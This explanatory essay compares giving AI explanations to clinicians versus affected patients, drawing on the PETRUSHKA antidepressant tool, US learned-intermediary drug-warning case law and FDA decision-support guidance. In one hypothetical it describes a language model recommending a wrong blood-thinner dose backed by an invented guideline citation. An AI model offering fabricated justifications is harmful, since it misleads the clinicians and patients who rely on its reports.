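# Giving AI explanations to expert intermediaries or to the people affected: which makes for better oversight

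## Who can receive an AI system's explanation, and what each recipient can do with it

Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide things about people, such as which drug to try, who gets a loan or who gets an interview. Many of these systems supply an explanation with the output. An explanation is any account of why a system gave an output or how far to trust it, including stated reasons, highlighted evidence, a confidence figure or a warning of known limits. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US regulator wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, is about as broad. It covers a device's "logic", the confidence intervals around its outputs and any patient groups that are scarce in its training data.

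An AI system's explanation can go to the affected person, to an expert intermediary, or to both. The affected person is the patient, borrower, claimant or other person who lives with the result of the decision. An expert intermediary is a trained person who receives information about a system or product and judges it, acts on it or passes it on for someone else. The choice of recipient affects how many of the system's mistakes people catch, and how much the affected person knows about a decision that will affect them.

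### One drug recommendation, sent three ways

PETRUSHKA is a web tool from the University of Oxford that helps adults with depression and their clinicians pick an antidepressant. As Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, the patient answers questions about her history and symptoms and says which side effects she would most like to avoid. The clinician enters her other illnesses and medicines, and can strike drugs off the list. For each remaining drug the software predicts how severe her symptoms will be after eight weeks, how likely she is to stop taking it, and how likely particular side effects are. The symptom prediction starts from fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, and adds the difference that clinical trials found between fluoxetine and the drug in question:

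predicted outcome with drug X = predicted outcome with fluoxetine + effect of X relative to fluoxetine

Symptoms, stopping and side effects each count for a third of a final score between 0 and 1. The patient's preferences determine how the third for side effects is split among nausea, weight gain and others.

Three drugs then appear on screen. Blue dots show how strongly the tool recommends each one, and bars and numbers show the predicted chance of five side effects. The clinician can also see predictions for all 30 side effects in the model, but the designers kept the full list off the patient's screen to avoid "information flooding". In this double route, the affected person and an expert intermediary both receive the explanation, in slightly different forms.

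When patients cannot see an AI system's output themselves, it can reach them only through an expert. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) gives a hypothetical example from surgery. A physician recommends removing a patient's prostate rather than active surveillance, and tells him about the operation's risks, including incontinence. She does not mention that she used an AI system to reach her recommendation, or that the system had analyzed his age, his tumor and other details in his health record.

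In the direct route, no clinician stands between the AI system and the patient. Utah has been trying something close to this since January 2026. A chatbot called Doctronic refills residents' prescriptions online without a doctor's visit, although human doctors review all of its orders in the first phase, as Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. Under the plan described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterward. From then on, the system brings in a clinician only when its own rules require one. The example is imperfect because a refill is a decision more than an explanation, but once the review ends, the patient (and perhaps a pharmacist) is best placed to notice a bad refill. Someone who asks a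 general chatbot whether two medicines mix and acts on the answer is a purer example. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) separates that pathway from the one where AI works "behind the clinician".

The person typing the question is an end user, meaning someone without specialist training who uses an AI system's output. The end user is often also the affected person, but not always. When a mother asks a chatbot about her son's tablets, she is the end user and he is the affected person. Cohen's prostate patient is affected but is not a user, because he never sees the output.

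The clinician in these examples is an expert in medicine but may know very little about machine learning. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) sorts the audiences for explanations by what they know. It rates doctors and bankers high on knowledge of their field and low on technical knowledge, and patients and customers low on both.

### Catching an error

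An explanation can serve several purposes, and the best person to receive it depends on the purpose. Oversight gets most of the attention. It means checking a system's outputs with the ability to reject, correct or stop them, so someone who understands an explanation but has no power to change anything is not overseeing the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work.

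The most common failure is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Overreliance is easy to overlook when the system is good. Someone who accepts every output from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without having caught any of its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point, and reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

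Who can detect an AI system's error depends on the error. Etkin and Joralemon mention a chatbot that reported no problem with taking Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. An ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, which can send blood pressure dangerously low. Any prescriber would recognize the danger, but a patient would have no reason to doubt the answer, however clearly the chatbot explained it.

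*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application is turned down by a bank's automated system. The system finds her debt-to-income ratio too high, but the bank's figures are out of date. A loan officer would find nothing odd in the file, while Aisha would see the mistake at once if somebody showed her the ratio.

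Their example of Yaojun requires both kinds of knowledge. A hospital's model puts him at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. This is generally sensible, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron and low iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. To see that the prediction is probably wrong for him, someone has to know both his diagnosis and how it affects that reasoning.

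PETRUSHKA's known gaps show the same split. Ostinelli and colleagues say that the tool leaves out some antidepressants, such as nortriptyline, because drug companies would not share the trial data. They say it also leaves out some side effects that matter to patients, such as emotional blunting. A psychiatrist is more likely than a patient to notice the missing drug, but the missing side effect will be most obvious to a patient who has had it before.

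### Consenting, refusing and contesting

A patient who is able to consent must do so herself, so she needs to be told some of what the expert knows. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, start from the legal idea that a patient should be told whatever is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a health service. They would not have doctors mention every piece of software. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, which summarizes their framework, whether to tell the patient should depend on how much physical harm the tool could do and how far the patient can act on the information.

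The patient also needs different information. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, lists the system's purpose, its role relative to the clinician, its important limits, the alternatives and the possibility of error. By contrast, Dhar and colleagues design an explanation for busy clinicians of a hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Their explanation is a bar chart ranking the factors behind the patient's score. This is a reasonable choice for deciding whether to intervene. They acknowledge that it also risks excluding the patient, though simply sending her the chart would hardly fix that.

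Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they consider the evidence sufficient if it can trigger a review. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Both often rely on counterfactual explanations, which state how the output would have changed if some input had been different, but they need different ones. "One more internship would have got you an interview" helps a rejected applicant who plans to reapply, but gives them no grounds for challenging the rejection. An applicant told "You would have got an interview if you were white" has grounds for a challenge, but can't use the explanation to improve their next application.

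Both statements can be true of the same rejection, so an employer can disclose the one about the internship and withhold the other. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this practice explanation hacking. An expert who works for the organization that made the decision is therefore poorly suited to look for grounds to challenge it, however competent. The affected person has a motive to look for them, and often has the evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose low scores on personality tests kept him out of service jobs. He had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his condition had not affected his work, but the employers' software had no access to that information.

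The proposed remedy for people who don't know which questions to ask is a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. The case worker is also an expert intermediary, but one on the affected person's side. A doctor is already supposed to be on the patient's side, which is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions from medicine to lending or hiring.

### The steps in each route

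For the expert route to do everything people hope for, five things have to happen:

1. The expert receives the explanation, early enough for it to change the decision.
2. The expert understands it.
3. The expert checks the output against the case, and does not just take the explanation as a reason to agree.
4. The expert acts, by rejecting, correcting or stopping a bad output and letting a good one through.
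5. The expert tells the affected person what the system recommended, how far to trust it and what else is possible.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer, which fit the first four steps well. The overseer must know that a risk is present and what would avert it, have such an action available, be able to carry it out, and want to do so. These conditions don't cover the fifth step. Cohen's surgeon could meet all four, and her patient would still not know that an AI system had any part in his treatment. Conversely, a doctor who skips the check may miss a mistake in the system's advice but still tell the patient openly about that advice.

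The direct route is shorter:

1. The affected person receives the explanation, and knows that there is a decision and that an AI system had a part in it.
2. They understand it well enough to compare it with their own situation.
3. They act, by accepting, refusing, asking for a second look or contesting.

A route with fewer steps has fewer places to fail, but it can still be less reliable if one of its steps fails often. With made-up numbers, if every step worked nine times in ten and the failures were independent, the five-step chain would work 59% of the time and the three-step chain 73%. But nine in ten is generous for the second step when the reader has no training, and at six in ten the direct route would work only 49% of the time. The number of steps is therefore little help in comparing the routes until someone measures how often each step fails. The last step is also weaker than it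 looks, because a patient can refuse a drug on her own but usually needs a prescriber to get a different one.

When the expert and the affected person both receive an explanation, each may catch what the other misses, but that benefit shrinks if each assumes the other has checked. Wording the patient's explanation is also difficult. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) says that clinicians need to inspect the technical detail, while patients need accessible and "non-alarming" communication. That is reasonable, but sometimes the patient ought to be alarmed, and a warning softened too far doesn't help someone decide whether to refuse.

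### The best case for each recipient

The first argument for giving explanations to experts is that they know the field. A patient who reads that a drug carries a one-in-five chance of nausea can't easily tell whether that is high for an antidepressant, or whether it matters given her other medicines. Her doctor can judge both, with her records open. Doctors also see the system's output repeatedly. In PETRUSHKA, clinicians have their own accounts, while patients get a temporary login because they need the tool only once, when they start a new drug. A clinician who has watched it rank drugs for two hundred people could notice a pattern that no single patient could see, such as the tool repeatedly ranking one drug highly for patients it doesn't suit, and could report it to the developers. But a doctor who knows medicine doesn't necessarily understand the model, and Etkin and Joralemon note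 that legal scholars doubt whether a physician can meaningfully mediate between a patient and a system whose reasoning the physician can't see.

The argument for giving explanations to the affected person starts with her stake in the decision. A patient will take the tablets herself and has only her own case to think about, while her doctor has other patients waiting. She also knows things that may never reach her records, such as what she buys over the counter and whether she actually took the last prescription. Part of the choice depends on her preferences, such as whether she considers weight gain worse than insomnia, and PETRUSHKA includes her answer in its score. For people who can't get to a doctor or can't afford one, an explanation given directly to them may also be the only one available.

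Huang and Grote counter with the example of a patient with an unexplained headache. The physician asks about recent changes in lifestyle, and the patient can't think of anything relevant. She knows her own life better than anyone, but she can't tell which facts matter. This seems to be the most serious problem with giving explanations directly to the people affected, since it applies even when the reader is motivated and the explanation is clearly written.

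People affected by a decision need usable information to consent to it or contest it, so the dispute is over who should do the checking and whether experts can be relied on to pass information along. Drug law is relevant because it has long relied on experts in this way. Under the US learned intermediary doctrine, a drug or device maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing clinician. Experiments on AI judges are relevant because they are part of scalable oversight, the research on how people or weaker models can reliably judge systems more capable than themselves. Patients already face that problem, and their doctors may face it before long.

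## The legal rule that sends drug warnings to the doctor

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a large body of US law lets manufacturers warn the expert instead of the person affected. If a prescription drug injures a patient who knew nothing of the risk, the manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that it adequately warned her doctor.

Courts use the doctrine to decide who pays for an injury. The judges who developed it had views about how doctors behave, some of them quite plausible, but had not tested whether patients are harmed less when warnings go to doctors.

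### Who must warn whom

A company that sells a dangerous product must ordinarily warn the people likely to use it. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge John Minor Wisdom explained how this rule applies to products that cannot be made completely safe, such as live polio vaccine. The living virus that makes the vaccine so effective can, very rarely, cause polio. A court first asks whether the product is so dangerous that nobody should sell it at all. If its benefits outweigh its dangers, as the vaccine's did, the seller must still give proper warnings. Without them, the product is legally defective even if it was made exactly as the manufacturer intended.

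For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the warning goes to the doctor instead of the patient. Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024) set out the steps. The company must tell doctors about any real risk that the medical community doesn't already know about, but may leave out speculative or negligible risks. The doctor must then tell the patient whatever is material to her choice, and the patient decides.

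If the company warns the doctor but the doctor doesn't tell the patient, she can sue the doctor but not the company. If the company fails to warn the doctor, the patient can sue the company, even though its duty was to warn the doctor rather than her. She can claim negligence by proving that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it, or strict liability by proving only that the best science of the time could have revealed the risk. Either way, she must also prove that the missing warning led to her injury.

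An adequate warning has to reach doctors in a form they will notice. The Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967) concerned Aralen, a brand of chloroquine that doctors prescribed for arthritis. In a small percentage of patients, the drug destroyed part of the retina. Maxine Cornish took it daily from November 1958 to December 1962. The first medical article on the eye damage appeared in October 1959, and in 1960 the manufacturer added the risk to the "product cards" that its representatives gave to doctors. The company did not warn all doctors by letter until January 1963, when Cornish's sight was already permanently damaged. The jury heard testimony that doctors did not regularly look at the cards and might well miss a change in one. The jury found for Cornish, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

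The manufacturer also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court answered that a company that hasn't made reasonable efforts to warn is "liable regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". Texas's rule is easier on manufacturers. As the Fifth Circuit described it in *McNeil v. Wyeth* (2006), a warning to the doctor is adequate as a matter of law if it specifically mentions the circumstances the patient complains of.

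Malpractice law requires the doctor to choose the drug with proper professional care, and informed-consent law requires her to explain it to the patient. In California, she must explain the risks of the treatment, the risks of going without it and the chance that it will work. The patient then weighs these against her own "fears and hopes", a phrase Groban quotes from a 1972 case. The company's silence toward patients is defensible only because the law requires the doctor to speak to them.

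### From a dismissed claim to a Restatement

In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), West Virginia's Chief Justice Davis traced the first actual holding on this rule to a 1948 New York case, *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*. A thirteen-month-old child had died after receiving too large a dose of a prescription suppository. The New York court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer. It saw no reason to believe that a physician would replace his own knowledge of drugs with the manufacturer's, or that a physician who did rely on the manufacturer's information would prescribe without knowing that information.

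The phrase "learned intermediary", which manufacturers now rely on as a defense, comes from the Cornish case, where it was part of the reason for holding a manufacturer liable. The manufacturer had argued that it owed no warning about a reaction that affects only a few unusually sensitive people. Courts had accepted this argument for some over-the-counter products, partly because a warning about an allergy is useless to a shopper who doesn't know she has it. The Eighth Circuit replied that a patient on a prescription drug has a doctor, who can watch for the early symptoms if someone tells him what they are.

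The classic justification comes from Reyes, where Judge Wisdom wrote that prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently, and that the doctor's choice is "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The manufacturer lost that case too, for reasons explained below.

In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body, published its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that binds no court until the court adopts it. Under section 6(d), a prescription product is not reasonably safe unless reasonable warnings go to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". Warnings must go to the patient when the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position. Relying on the expert to receive the warning is therefore conditional on what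 the expert can do with it. The section covers only products that legally require a prescription, so it does not apply to a bank's credit model or most other AI systems.

### What the courts took for granted

The courts' reasons for trusting the doctor with the warning come down to four claims about her:

- She understands the risk, which most patients would not.
- She knows the patient's history and particular susceptibilities.
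- She uses her own judgment about whether this patient should take this drug.
- She will tell the patient what the patient needs to know.

Judges added that manufacturers had no practical way to reach each patient, and that direct warnings would interfere with the doctor-patient relationship. A California court also said in 1971 that a patient with "limited understanding" of a technical warning might refuse a drug and so endanger his life. Groban repeated that concern in 2024.

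The courts supported these claims mostly with common sense. In a 1978 case that Davis quotes at length, the Washington Supreme Court thought the reasons for the rule "should be obvious" and said that a manufacturer that had properly informed the physician "may reasonably assume" that he would use the information in the patient's best interest. That assumption may be good enough for deciding lawsuits, since a court has to assign the duty to someone and a patient whose doctor falls short can sue the doctor. But it is little evidence of how often doctors misread a warning or keep it to themselves, and the opinions did not rest on any comparison of injuries between warning doctors and warning patients directly.

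### Vaccination without a doctor

Glynn Davis took polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, and contracted polio. The vaccine was a prescription product, but no doctor had considered whether it was right for him. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (Merrill, 1968), the Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer was responsible for getting a warning to him. The company could warn people itself or require the vaccine's buyers to do so.

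The Reyes case extended this to an ordinary county clinic. In May 1970 a nurse in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral vaccine. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralyzed from the waist down. Every vial came with a leaflet from the manufacturer about the dangers. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not normally pass the warnings on, and she did not tell Anita's mother about them.

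Wyeth pointed out that Anita's parents had asked for the vaccine, that a nurse rather than a pharmacist had given it, and that the company had played no active part in the clinic. Wisdom thought none of this mattered, since nobody had weighed the risks for Anita individually. Wyeth also couldn't claim ignorance, because its own expert witness testified that the industry was well aware that most people got the vaccine in mass programs or county clinics.

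It is less clear that a warning would have changed anything. The court decided the lawsuit by presuming that Anita's parents would have heeded one, and noted that some local pediatricians had begun giving infants a killed-virus vaccine first. But Wyeth's witnesses said the county was then having a polio epidemic, and a well-informed parent might have accepted a tiny risk from the vaccine to avoid a larger one from the disease.

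### A warning that reached both people

The premise that the doctor makes the decision and keeps the patient informed was doubtful for oral contraceptives. Carole MacDonald began taking Ortho's pill in 1973, at twenty-six. She saw her gynecologist once a year and left with a twelve-month prescription. In July 1976 she had a stroke that killed about a fifth of her brain tissue. She testified that the gynecologist had told her only that the pill might cause bloating.

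The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned the gynecologist but not MacDonald. Under the usual rule, a manufacturer wins if it adequately warned the doctor, so the trial judge ruled for Ortho. Abrams (1985), writing for the highest court in Massachusetts in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, reinstated the jury's verdict. She reasoned that healthy women generally choose the pill for themselves, that the doctor's role is relatively passive, and that a patient can't be expected to remember a conversation for a year. She also reasoned that direct warnings were practical, since the FDA already required written information for users.

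MacDonald had received a direct warning, and testified that she had read it. The dispenser carried a warning that the pill could cause abnormal blood clotting "which can be fatal". The booklet mentioned clots in the brain. It put the yearly death rate from clotting for healthy women under 35 at 1 in 66,000 on the pill and 1 in 500,000 off it. Neither text contained the word "stroke". MacDonald said she had not realized clotting could mean a stroke, and would not have taken the pill if she had.

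Abrams held that a jury could reasonably find this warning inadequate. A warning can be inadequate in its facts, wording or form, and it may also be inadequate if it is late or "reluctant in tone". The jury might also have thought that some outcomes are worse than death, and that a warning about death did not cover them. In 1978 the FDA changed its rules to require the dispenser to name stroke.

The case is awkward for supporters of either route. If MacDonald's testimony was accurate, the doctor had the information but told her little of it, and she received the booklet but didn't understand its most important point, so warning both of them did not help much.

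Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought the booklet had been clear enough. He also made a good general case for the expert route, arguing that a doctor, unlike a printed sheet, can fit the explanation to the patient, including one who doesn't know that her history puts her at unusual risk. And he objected that the majority had assumed facts about passive doctors that were not established in the record. That objection seems right, although it also applies to much of the reasoning behind the doctrine.

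### Advertising to patients

O'Hern (1999), in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, addressed a bigger change. Norplant was a contraceptive consisting of six hormone capsules that a clinician placed under the skin of the upper arm. The women who sued said Wyeth had promoted it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*, praising its convenience without mentioning the pain and scarring that could follow removal. The New Jersey Supreme Court had to take their account as true at that stage of the case.

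O'Hern thought that consumer advertising undermined nearly every premise of the doctrine. An industry that spent $1.3 billion on such advertising in 1998 could hardly claim that it couldn't reach patients. People who ask for a drug by name take part in the decision. Doctors had less time to explain risks than they once did, and a company that urges patients to request its product already intrudes on the doctor-patient relationship. O'Hern conceded that one premise, the complexity of the subject, might survive. The court held that consumers could sue a manufacturer that advertised to them without an adequate warning, though New Jersey law presumes that a warning is adequate if the FDA approved it.

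This shows that a company can get a message to patients, but not that patients can evaluate it or that doctors have stopped exercising judgment. The trial judge in the same case had observed that advertising does not reduce the physician to carrying out the woman's wishes, and no woman could get Norplant without an office procedure. O'Hern is more persuasive on fairness, because a company that chooses to tell patients about a drug's benefits has little excuse for leaving out its dangers.

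Few other courts agreed. Earlier in 1999, the Fifth Circuit had applied the doctrine to Norplant under Texas law. No other jurisdiction followed Perez until West Virginia did in 2007, according to the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*, an article hostile to both decisions. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had created its own advertising exception.

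### West Virginia's rejection

West Virginia went further than making an exception to the rule. In May 1999 Nancy Gellner's doctor prescribed her Propulsid and gave her samples that representatives of Janssen, the manufacturer, had left with him. She died suddenly on the third day. Janssen said that it had warned the doctor properly and that he should never have prescribed the drug, given her other conditions and medicines. The doctor said the warnings were inadequate. Janssen wanted the trial court to exclude any suggestion that it should have warned Gellner herself.

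The state's highest court refused to adopt the doctrine at all, by three votes to two. Chief Justice Davis called its justifications "largely outdated and unpersuasive". Davis noted that spending on consumer drug advertising had risen from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001, and argued that if companies could warn patients under all the existing exceptions, they could warn them in general. Because companies profited from the drugs and knew the dangers, Davis thought it reasonable to expect them to warn the people who bore the risk. The Federalist Society article makes the fair objection that Gellner's case involved no advertising.

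Much of the disagreement in the other opinions was about liability. Justice Maynard (2007), concurring in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, imagined a small-town doctor and a drug company facing the same lawsuit. He complained that the doctrine would let the company drop out and leave the doctor to defend the suit. Starcher (2007), also concurring, thought the doctrine had too many exceptions for anyone to apply it consistently. The dissent would have kept the doctrine, along with the exceptions in the Restatement.

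The judges disagreed about how many states accepted the doctrine. A federal court in 2002 counted 48 states that applied or recognized it. Davis counted 22, including only statutes and decisions by each state's highest court. Most of the gap comes from states where lower courts used the rule or where federal judges predicted that the state would adopt it, so a state missing from her list had not necessarily rejected it.

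In 2016 the West Virginia legislature reversed the state's rejection of the doctrine by passing a statute, section 55-7-30 of the state code, that adopted it as a defense for makers of prescription drugs and devices. The legislature did not resolve whether Davis was right about doctors and patients.

### Would the patient have refused?

When a manufacturer has failed to warn the doctor, the patient still has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference. It might have changed what the doctor prescribed or whether the patient accepted the treatment. The deciding question in *Himes v. Somatics* was whether a change in the patient's decision was enough.

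Michelle Himes had severe depression. After at least nine drugs failed, her doctor gave her 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a brief current through the head to cause a seizure. She said she had heard only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of those risks. Somatics, which made the device, argued that her claim therefore failed, and the trial court agreed. A federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court what state law required.

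Groban rejected the company's position. In California a patient can now establish this part of her case in either of two ways:

1. With a proper warning, the doctor would not have prescribed the treatment.
2. The doctor would have passed the warning on, and a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused, even though the doctor still recommended the treatment.

His main argument was based on informed consent. If only the doctor's decision counted, requiring doctors to tell patients about risks would be pointless. Patients sometimes turn down good advice, and they have a right to. The doctrine sends the warning through the doctor so that the patient can make an informed choice, and it would be odd to use the doctrine as a reason for ignoring that choice.

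The second way is hard to prove because the patient's testimony that she would have refused isn't enough. She is speaking after the injury and may sincerely but wrongly believe it. The court instead considers whether a prudent person in her position would have refused, given how ill she was, what else she had tried and how much benefit she could expect. Personal circumstances count too, and Groban cited a paraplegic man who depended on his arms and shoulders to move around. A jury could find that a prudent person in his position would have refused a shoulder procedure that might tear his rotator cuff. But Groban accepted that few prudent people would refuse a treatment that their doctor considered a last resort to save their life. He left it to the federal courts to decide whether Himes was one of them.

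Himes also argued that if Somatics failed to warn her doctor, it then owed a warning to her. The court disagreed, saying that the duty is to warn the doctor and that failing to do so doesn't create a duty to warn the patient.

Courts elsewhere have not settled on one answer. Decisions from the highest courts of Mississippi, New Jersey and Ohio suggest that a better warning must have changed the doctor's choice, though Groban notes that none of them expressly considered Himes's argument. The Fifth Circuit sided with the patient on this question in McNeil, reasoning that a poor label "effectively sabotages the function of the intermediary" when the doctor would have repeated a better one and the patient would have refused. Boranian, who writes for a blog on the manufacturers' side, says that plaintiffs have since tried to apply Himes more broadly than its terms allow. He also says, correctly,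 that Himes left the basic rule alone, so in California the warning still goes to the doctor.

Both ways of proving the case depend on the doctor having paid attention to the warning. At the hearing, Somatics's lawyer said that Himes's doctor had never read any of the material the company sent him, so a stronger warning would have changed nothing. The court declined to decide whether that would defeat a claim. If it does, a manufacturer that gave a poor warning could escape liability because the doctor didn't read it.

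## Who must be given explanations under current AI law

A developer whose software recommends the wrong drug may be safer from a lawsuit if a doctor reviews the recommendation before it reaches the patient. Etkin and Joralemon reach this conclusion by applying the learned intermediary doctrine to two uses of AI. In the first, software might flag a drug interaction in the patient's electronic record for the doctor to consider. A court could treat her like a doctor who reads a drug label, and dismiss a claim that the developer should have warned the patient. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient directly. There is no doctor to warn, so the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies, and the developer owes any duty to warn to the patient.

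Etkin and Joralemon say only that the doctrine "may still shield" the developer of software used by clinicians, and cite no court that has applied it to such software. One reason to doubt that it applies is that a doctor chooses the drugs she prescribes, but her hospital usually chooses the software. Even if it did apply, the doctrine covers only failures to warn, so a patient could still sue over a badly designed system, or sue the doctor for following it carelessly.

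### Whether doctors can answer for the software

Courts trust doctors with drug warnings because they assume that doctors understand the risks. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) worries that if courts assume the same about AI, they might reject an injured patient's claim partly because the FDA had dealt with the device and partly because a physician had applied her expertise. Tschider argues that the FDA's approach may do little to prevent injuries, since the agency has come to intervene less rigorously and lacks expertise in AI. If the physician couldn't evaluate the device either, the patient would go uncompensated for a mistake that nobody could have caught.

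Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that a doctor may be less able than the developer to notice a failure. Xu's hypothetical patient is 82, weighs 58 kg, has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL (a sign of weak kidneys), and needs the blood thinner apixaban for an irregular heartbeat. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but the prescribing information halves it for anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets all three. A language model reads the record correctly but still recommends 5 mg, citing guideline text that doesn't exist. The hurried doctor approves the dose, and the patient bleeds badly enough to need intensive care.

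The example shows how an invented reason can make a wrong answer more convincing, but not that the developer would have been better at spotting this error. The dosing rule is on the drug's label and the three numbers are in the record, so a doctor or pharmacist could compare them in a minute without knowing anything about language models. The developer doesn't know about this patient, but can run the model on thousands of cases and count how often it invents a guideline, which no single doctor can do. A doctor who knew that figure would have a better idea of when to check the label. The doctrine might therefore survive for AI if courts treated a warning as adequate only when it covered where a model fails and how often, and not just the fact that AI can make mistakes.

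The usual reply to Xu is that the clinician still knows the patient and can refuse the advice. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) support the first point in *Beyond Automation*, arguing that recognizing the patient as a person and interpreting evidence in its context are separate tasks that technical performance can't replace. They add that oversight requires the human in the process to be competent and independent. But the power to refuse prevents harm only if something prompts the clinician to use it, and a fluent justification makes that less likely.

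*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make tech companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in avoiding this responsibility, but their position complicates the case for treating their members as learned intermediaries.

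### The US test for decision-support software

In the United States, having a professional in the middle also helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Congress decided in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, that some clinical decision support software is not a medical device. Developers can sell it without FDA clearance or approval. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, software has to meet all four of the statute's criteria to qualify:

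1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

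The fourth criterion is a condition for an exemption, though it comes close to a duty to explain. A developer that can't or doesn't want to meet it can go through device regulation instead.

For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling the professional what the software is for, what data it needs, how it arrives at its recommendations and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant details about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The FDA wants the most useful information first, with further detail available, so that the professional isn't overloaded.

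The FDA would exempt a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies if, among other things, the oncologist gets the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, and an indication of which studies best match her patient. It would regulate a similar program that ranks depression treatments without supplying the full reports or identifying the closest studies. The depression program might be just as accurate, but a psychiatrist who doubted its ranking couldn't trace it to the evidence. The exemption doesn't depend on anyone reading the reports, and whether clinicians can and do review them is an empirical question.

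Xu thinks language models fail this criterion if one takes it seriously. The basis of an answer is probability calculations that no doctor can usefully inspect, and the explanation a model writes afterward is just more output. The model may cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim. A single confident recommendation also hides the model's uncertainty.

The argument about hidden calculations seems too demanding. A doctor can't inspect a colleague's brain either, and the FDA mainly asks for a summary of the method and evidence that she can weigh for herself. The problem of real papers cited for claims they don't support is harder to answer. The doctor has to open each paper to check, and by then she has done much of the work the software was supposed to save her.

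The FDA accepts that an explanation is little use to someone who has no time to read it. Software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, can't meet the fourth criterion, partly because people rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. But the FDA has not said exactly how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical. The doctor in Xu's example is choosing a long-term medicine in an ordinary outpatient clinic but is still too rushed to check the dose.

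The most important change in January 2026, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists first, concerned software that gives a single answer, such as one particular antibiotic. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, such software could not qualify as non-device software, so developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one made sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has not explained how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. Adding bad options to a list helps nobody, but a list at least requires the doctor to choose rather than just agree.

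The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, which made little practical difference. Covington notes that the agency announced no new policy on tools for patients and didn't directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

### Software for patients

The exemption covers only software for professionals, so the FDA treats software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, however well it explains them. The agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool, is British, but a US version would probably be a device because patients also see the recommended drugs. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would therefore have a reason to show the explanation only to clinicians. Clinicians could still share it with patients, but the developer would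 have little reason to write it so that patients could follow it.

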